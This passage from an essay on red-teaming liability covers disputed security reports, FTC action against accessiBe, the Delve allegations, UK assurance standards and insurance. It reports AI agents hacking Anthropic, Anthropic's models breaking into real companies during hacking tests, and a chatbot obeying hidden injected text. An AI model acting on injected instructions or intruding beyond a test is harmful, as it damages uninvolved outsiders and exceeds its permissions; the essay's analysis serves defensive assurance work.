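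The "under 12 hours" figure in the headlines needs the same caution as a success rate. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's software. Both can be true if Cathedral started counting when it turned to the third-party tools. But a reader who sees only the shorter figure will think the job was easier than it was, just as the charity's director would if the specialist had left out her 11 failed documents.

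Both companies had money at stake. Cathedral sells security tools, so a dramatic finding is good advertising for it. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that investors valued Cathedral at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies were employing it. Anthropic had a reason to minimise the finding because it was weeks away from the stock-market debut that Matthews (2026) describes in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*.

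The most useful opinion came from someone outside both companies, Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, who read the report at the Post's request. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. His opinion supports the finding but does not settle whether Cathedral broke the rules. A small client and its tester could resolve most disputes the same way, by agreeing on a third person to read the evidence. Two hours of that person's time at $150 an hour would cost $300.

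### Untrue claims about coverage

A false claim about coverage may be the easiest of the four faults for a small client to prove. If the specialist writes that she submitted 60 documents and the charity's log contains four uploads, the charity can show the discrepancy without an expert. It should therefore keep the staging copy's logs for as long as it relies on the report.

The closest legal parallel comes from website accessibility, another market for cheap automated compliance. American businesses face more than 2,200 lawsuits a year over websites that people with disabilities cannot use, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Checking a website properly and rewriting its code can be slow and expensive, so companies began selling plug-ins that promised to do the job automatically. One company, accessiBe, advertised compliance within 48 hours for $490 a year.

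In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that accessiBe had made false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims that its plug-in could make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2025) reports that, according to the FTC, the plug-in sometimes failed on basic components such as menus, headings and tables. The FTC also accused accessiBe of presenting paid articles and reviews as independent opinions.

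The FTC later voted 3-0 to approve a final order requiring accessiBe to pay $1 million. The order bars the company from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any website compliant or keep it compliant, and from misrepresenting endorsements as independent.

If a provider sells a scan as proof that a chatbot is "fully secure", a regulator would find that claim harder to disprove than a similar claim that a website meets the accessibility guidelines. The guidelines contain requirements that anybody can check on a page, while "secure" has no agreed test. Specific statements such as "we tested your upload form" or "this scan covers every OWASP category" can be shown to be false. A buyer who gets them in writing gains some legal protection, whatever the quality of the test.

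The FTC can act before any customer proves a loss, and filing a complaint is free. But the agency chooses its cases, and customers cannot sue under the FTC Act. Some American states let customers sue under state deceptive trade laws. Affinity also brought such a claim, and the judge let it proceed in case Nevada law applied. Customers with small losses may also be able to combine them in a class action. *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe* (Roselli, 2025) lists one filed against accessiBe in July 2024.

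Under English law's Misrepresentation Act 1967, once a client proves that a provider's false sales claim led it to sign the contract and caused a loss, the provider has to show that it had reasonable grounds for believing the claim. Fraud is harder to prove, since the client must show that the provider knew the claim was false or didn't care whether it was true. But courts generally don't let a liability cap protect a firm from its own fraud.

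#### The accusations against Delve

In 2026, a dispute over allegedly unearned security reports affected hundreds of small companies. Delve, an American startup, sells software that helps businesses obtain security certificates and SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion of a company's security measures. In *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous group of customers alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and sent them to firms that signed without checking. Corporate Compliance Insights reports the group's claim that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical mistakes.

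Delve's founders deny the accusations, calling them "a coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context (The Tech, 2026). The startup programme Y Combinator removed Delve, which one founder described as simply parting ways. Neither the accusations nor the removal is a court finding.

The post's lead writer accuses Delve of offering a public page that listed the company's security measures before the company had done any of the work. The page listed a penetration test, but the company only ever had a vulnerability scan. The writer also describes a sales call in which the price fell from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certificate and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if all $6,000 went to the testers, they would earn $30 an hour, half the rate Lin and colleagues assumed for a professional.

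In the same account, the writer's company adopted policies that it knew were inaccurate because it didn't have time to rewrite them. A client in that position can hardly claim to have been deceived, and it may mislead the customers and investors who receive the policies. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) says that liability for flawed certificates may fall on the companies that relied on them. If the invented charity tells a funder it has had a full penetration test when it has only had a scan, the funder's complaint will be against the charity.

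### Leaked data and harm to outsiders

If the specialist loses client files, the charity is still responsible for them under British and EU data-protection law, because it decides why and how to use the data. It may have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about the loss, and affected clients can claim compensation from it. The charity can then try to recover the money from the specialist, up to any cap in the contract.

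To do that, the charity has to trace the leak to her, which is difficult if the same eviction notice was also on the web supplier's server and in three staff members' inboxes. Using fake clients in the test removes most of the danger and also makes a leak easier to trace. If the charity gives each outside tester a different set of fake names and one of those names appears online, it knows whose copy leaked.

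A test can also harm people who never agreed to it. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into real companies on three occasions during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic said that Irregular, an outside firm it had hired, gave the models internet access because of a "misunderstanding" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic discovered the break-ins when it reviewed its records after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed them until that week.

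Such victims have no contract with anyone involved, so they would naturally claim for negligence or unauthorised access, against the tester, the client or both. The word "misunderstanding" leaves unclear which of them made the mistake, and the answer would probably depend on who had agreed to block the connection. A tester's agent that escapes from a staging copy could cause losses far larger than the price of the test, which is the strongest reason for a small deployer to put that responsibility in writing.

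### What insurance adds

A tester's professional indemnity insurance usually covers only claims made while the policy is in force, regardless of when the tester did the work. If a charity discovers a careless omission in a report in 2028, but the tester dropped her policy in 2027, there may be no insurance to cover the claim. These policies also commonly exclude dishonesty, so the insurer may be least likely to pay when the tester's conduct was worst.

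Her policy won't pay for an honest miss either, because it covers only what she legally owes. The charity must bear that loss itself or insure against it. Some cyber policies pay for notifying clients and restoring systems whoever was at fault, but a policy written before the charity had a chatbot may not cover what the chatbot does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests about AI exclusions. Until the position is clear, a director should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers wrong advice and leaks by an AI assistant.

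Insurers can also influence who does the testing, since they pay if it goes badly, but their approval does not guarantee good work. Affinity chose Trustwave from a short list of acceptable firms that its insurer had supplied. A charity that relies on a misleading report to answer "yes" to "Have you had a penetration test?" on an insurer's questionnaire may also give the insurer grounds to contest a later claim.

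### Why Britain started with professional standards

Courts judge negligence by comparing a tester's work with what a competent tester would have done. In an established profession, written standards largely define this, but AI testing has few that everyone accepts. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is an attempt to fill that gap. It describes a market of more than 524 companies, worth about £1 billion in 2024, in which buyers cannot easily judge quality. Some certificates in AI assurance already existed, but none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body.

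The government considered improving quality by supporting professional certification or registration for individuals, a quality mark for particular testing processes, or accreditation for whole firms. It chose to begin with individuals.

The roadmap argues against certifying processes first, partly because of cost. It cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval took six months to a year on average and many firms stayed out because of the expense. AI assurance firms also combine methods differently for each client, so a certificate for one method would cover only part of a job. Experts still disagree about good practice, so a certificate could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and discourage firms from changing their methods.

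Firms would be difficult to accredit because there were few technical standards to assess them against, and their services varied so much that general requirements would be hard to write. UKAS was running a pilot for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI under the standard ISO/IEC 42001. Such a certificate shows that a company has a system for managing risks, but it doesn't show that anyone has tested the company's chatbot by attacking it.

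The government thought a regulated profession would be premature even for individuals. It planned a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills testers need, and a list of the information they need from clients. Certification or registration would come later, possibly starting with auditors. In the roadmap, the government also announced the £11 million assurance fund, with a first round due in spring 2026.

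Others have moved faster on accrediting firms. CREST opened its scheme for firms that test AI in August 2026, 11 months after the roadmap, and Singapore has announced a scheme to certify such firms. The roadmap's objections still partly apply, because accreditation based on today's methods may soon be out of date. But CREST's scheme covers one fairly specific service rather than everything the government calls assurance, so common requirements are easier to write.

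For a small client, complaining to a professional or accreditation body is cheaper than suing. The client does not need to prove financial loss, and a firm that depends on its membership or accreditation has a reason to respond. However, such a body can usually discipline a member but not compensate the client, and it has no authority over a tester who never joined.

Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw auditors' accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Their plan is for audits of the largest AI developers. A body that checked even a small random sample of ordinary red-team reports would help clients who can't judge a report themselves, though somebody would have to pay for it.

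### How much the tester took on trust

Two reports can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit can tell how much confidence it deserves. They designed the levels for frontier developers, meaning companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best.

| Level | Basis for the auditors' conclusions | Position in January 2026 |
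|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides; mostly about particular systems | The best existing practice, and the proposed starting point |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a fuller check of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
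| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A charity's red-team report does not belong on this scale, because it covers one product and not the organisation behind the model. The specialist cannot inspect how the developer trained the base model, so including an AAL in the report would mislead readers. But the specialist can easily adopt the practice of stating what they took on trust.

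In the invented charity's case, the specialist saw the calendar return another client's appointment. She read in a log that the hidden line had reached the model. She has only the web supplier's word that it deletes uploaded documents after 30 days. If all three appear in the report in the same confident tone, the director cannot tell that the evidence for the last is much weaker. Labelling it "the supplier told us; we did not check" also makes responsibility clearer if it proves false.

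Brundage and colleagues make two further proposals that suit small tests. An audit should state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and lapse when those conditions no longer apply. The company under audit should also be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. For a charity, a few days to read a draft would be enough. The specialist could keep a copy of her first draft so that anyone can later check whether a change corrected an error or removed an embarrassing finding.

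### Who pays the tester, and what else the tester sells

Financial auditors are usually paid by the companies they audit, and Brundage and colleagues worry about the same arrangement in AI. They recommend mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, a waiting period for staff who move between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

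When a charity buys a test for its own use, it wants to know about any faults, so the tester gains little by hiding them. She may gain by exaggerating them, since a long report looks like good value and can lead to more work. The incentive reverses when the client wants a clean report to show to others. A software supplier that commissions a test to reassure 300 customers would rather see no failures, and a tester who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to understate them. Those customers should ask who paid, who chose the scope, and whether the tester could publish an unfavourable result.

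Delve's accusers describe an extreme version of this conflict. American accounting rules require the firm that judges a company's security measures to be independent of those who put the measures in place. DeepDelver alleges that Delve in effect put the measures in place and judged them. A small deployer can create the same conflict by accident by letting the web supplier that built its assistant write the only test report.

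Testers who also sell a fix have a subtler reason to bias their advice. Suppose the specialist's firm sold a filter for $200 a month. Her evidence about the appointment leak would be just as good, but she might recommend the filter instead of a permission check that the web supplier could add to the calendar in half a day. The filter would bring her firm $2,400 a year and leave the calendar's fault in place. The client can reduce this risk by asking for at least one remedy that the tester doesn't sell.

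OpenAI's agreement to buy Promptfoo creates another conflict of interest, because a tool owned by one model developer may grade both that company's models and its competitors'. Bias could enter unintentionally. For example, the owner's engineers could train a model against the tool's attacks before release, so that the model does better on this tool than on others. This possibility is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that this has happened. Outsiders can inspect Promptfoo's tool because it is open source. A deployer comparing two companies' models can also have a third company's model judge a sample of the replies.

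### Telling the companies whose software is at fault

Some faults are the responsibility of companies other than the client and the tester. In the charity's appointment leak, the web supplier is responsible for the calendar code, which nine other charities also use, and the model's developer is responsible for the model sometimes following instructions in hidden text. A tester sworn to complete secrecy couldn't tell either company, so the contract should let her report a fault privately to whoever can fix it, without naming the client.

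A private report does not always lead to a quick repair. Matthews describes how the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Suppliers had released fixes for the five flaws that the researchers had publicly identified, but not for many of those reported privately. Publicity may not have prompted the fixes, however, because researchers often delay publication until a fix is ready.

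A supplier may fix a flaw without telling the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the three companies paid a researcher for finding flaws in their AI agents but did not publicise the flaws. Silence gives attackers less to copy, but it also leaves small deployers unaware that they should update. It also makes it hard to call a tester careless for not checking for a flaw that the supplier knew about but never disclosed.

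Testers also need protection when they report faults. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbours", legal protections for testers who act in good faith and follow established practice. Anthropic's programme gave Cathedral permission to test, but the two companies still argued about whether Cathedral had kept to the programme's terms. The charity's specialist has permission to attack a staging copy, but if she suspects a flaw in the model developer's own servers, she should report what she has already seen and get that company's consent before testing further.

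### The case for stricter liability

Since small clients can rarely prove negligence, the law could impose strict liability, making testers pay for every loss that a missed flaw causes, however careful they were. Its main attraction is that it would punish shallow work even when the client couldn't recognise it.

In the earlier example, a careful test costs a firm $9,000 and a shallow one costs $1,500. Suppose a missed flaw leads to a $100,000 loss after 2% of careful tests and 10% of shallow ones. Under strict liability, a firm would have to set aside an average of $2,000 for each careful test and $10,000 for each shallow one. The total cost would then be $11,000 for a careful test and $11,500 for a shallow one. Careful firms could charge less than their shallow rivals, and buyers would no longer need to tell them apart.

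With the same numbers, the charity would end up with no outside test, which is worse for its clients than a limited one. The cheapest test on the market now costs $11,000, and the charity has $1,500. Honest providers that sell a basic scan and label it as one would disappear along with the dishonest ones. So would most volunteers and student clinics, who can't set aside thousands of dollars for work they do free.

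Strict liability might also miss the firms it is mainly aimed at, because a firm without assets or insurance can close when a large claim arrives and reopen under another name. Compulsory insurance would prevent some of this, but insurers have little experience of how often missed AI flaws cause losses, so they would probably charge more. Testers who feared claims might lengthen their reports by listing every trivial oddity as a possible danger, or exclude anything difficult from the scope.

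The objection is much weaker for faults that a tester can avoid. It takes almost no effort to describe a scan as a scan, count attempts honestly, admit that nobody tested photographs and delete client files on time, so a student clinic could meet the same standard on these points as a large consultancy. Heavy liability for false claims of coverage and careless handling of data would therefore burden dishonest and sloppy firms far more than honest, low-priced ones.

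Ordinary negligence with a modest liability cap is a reasonable rule for missed flaws. The charity bears most of the loss when a competent tester overlooks something, which is hard on a small organisation. But the charity decides what the assistant can reach, so it can reduce that loss by removing a tool or a source of data. The specialist has only ten hours and can't control the assistant's access after she leaves.
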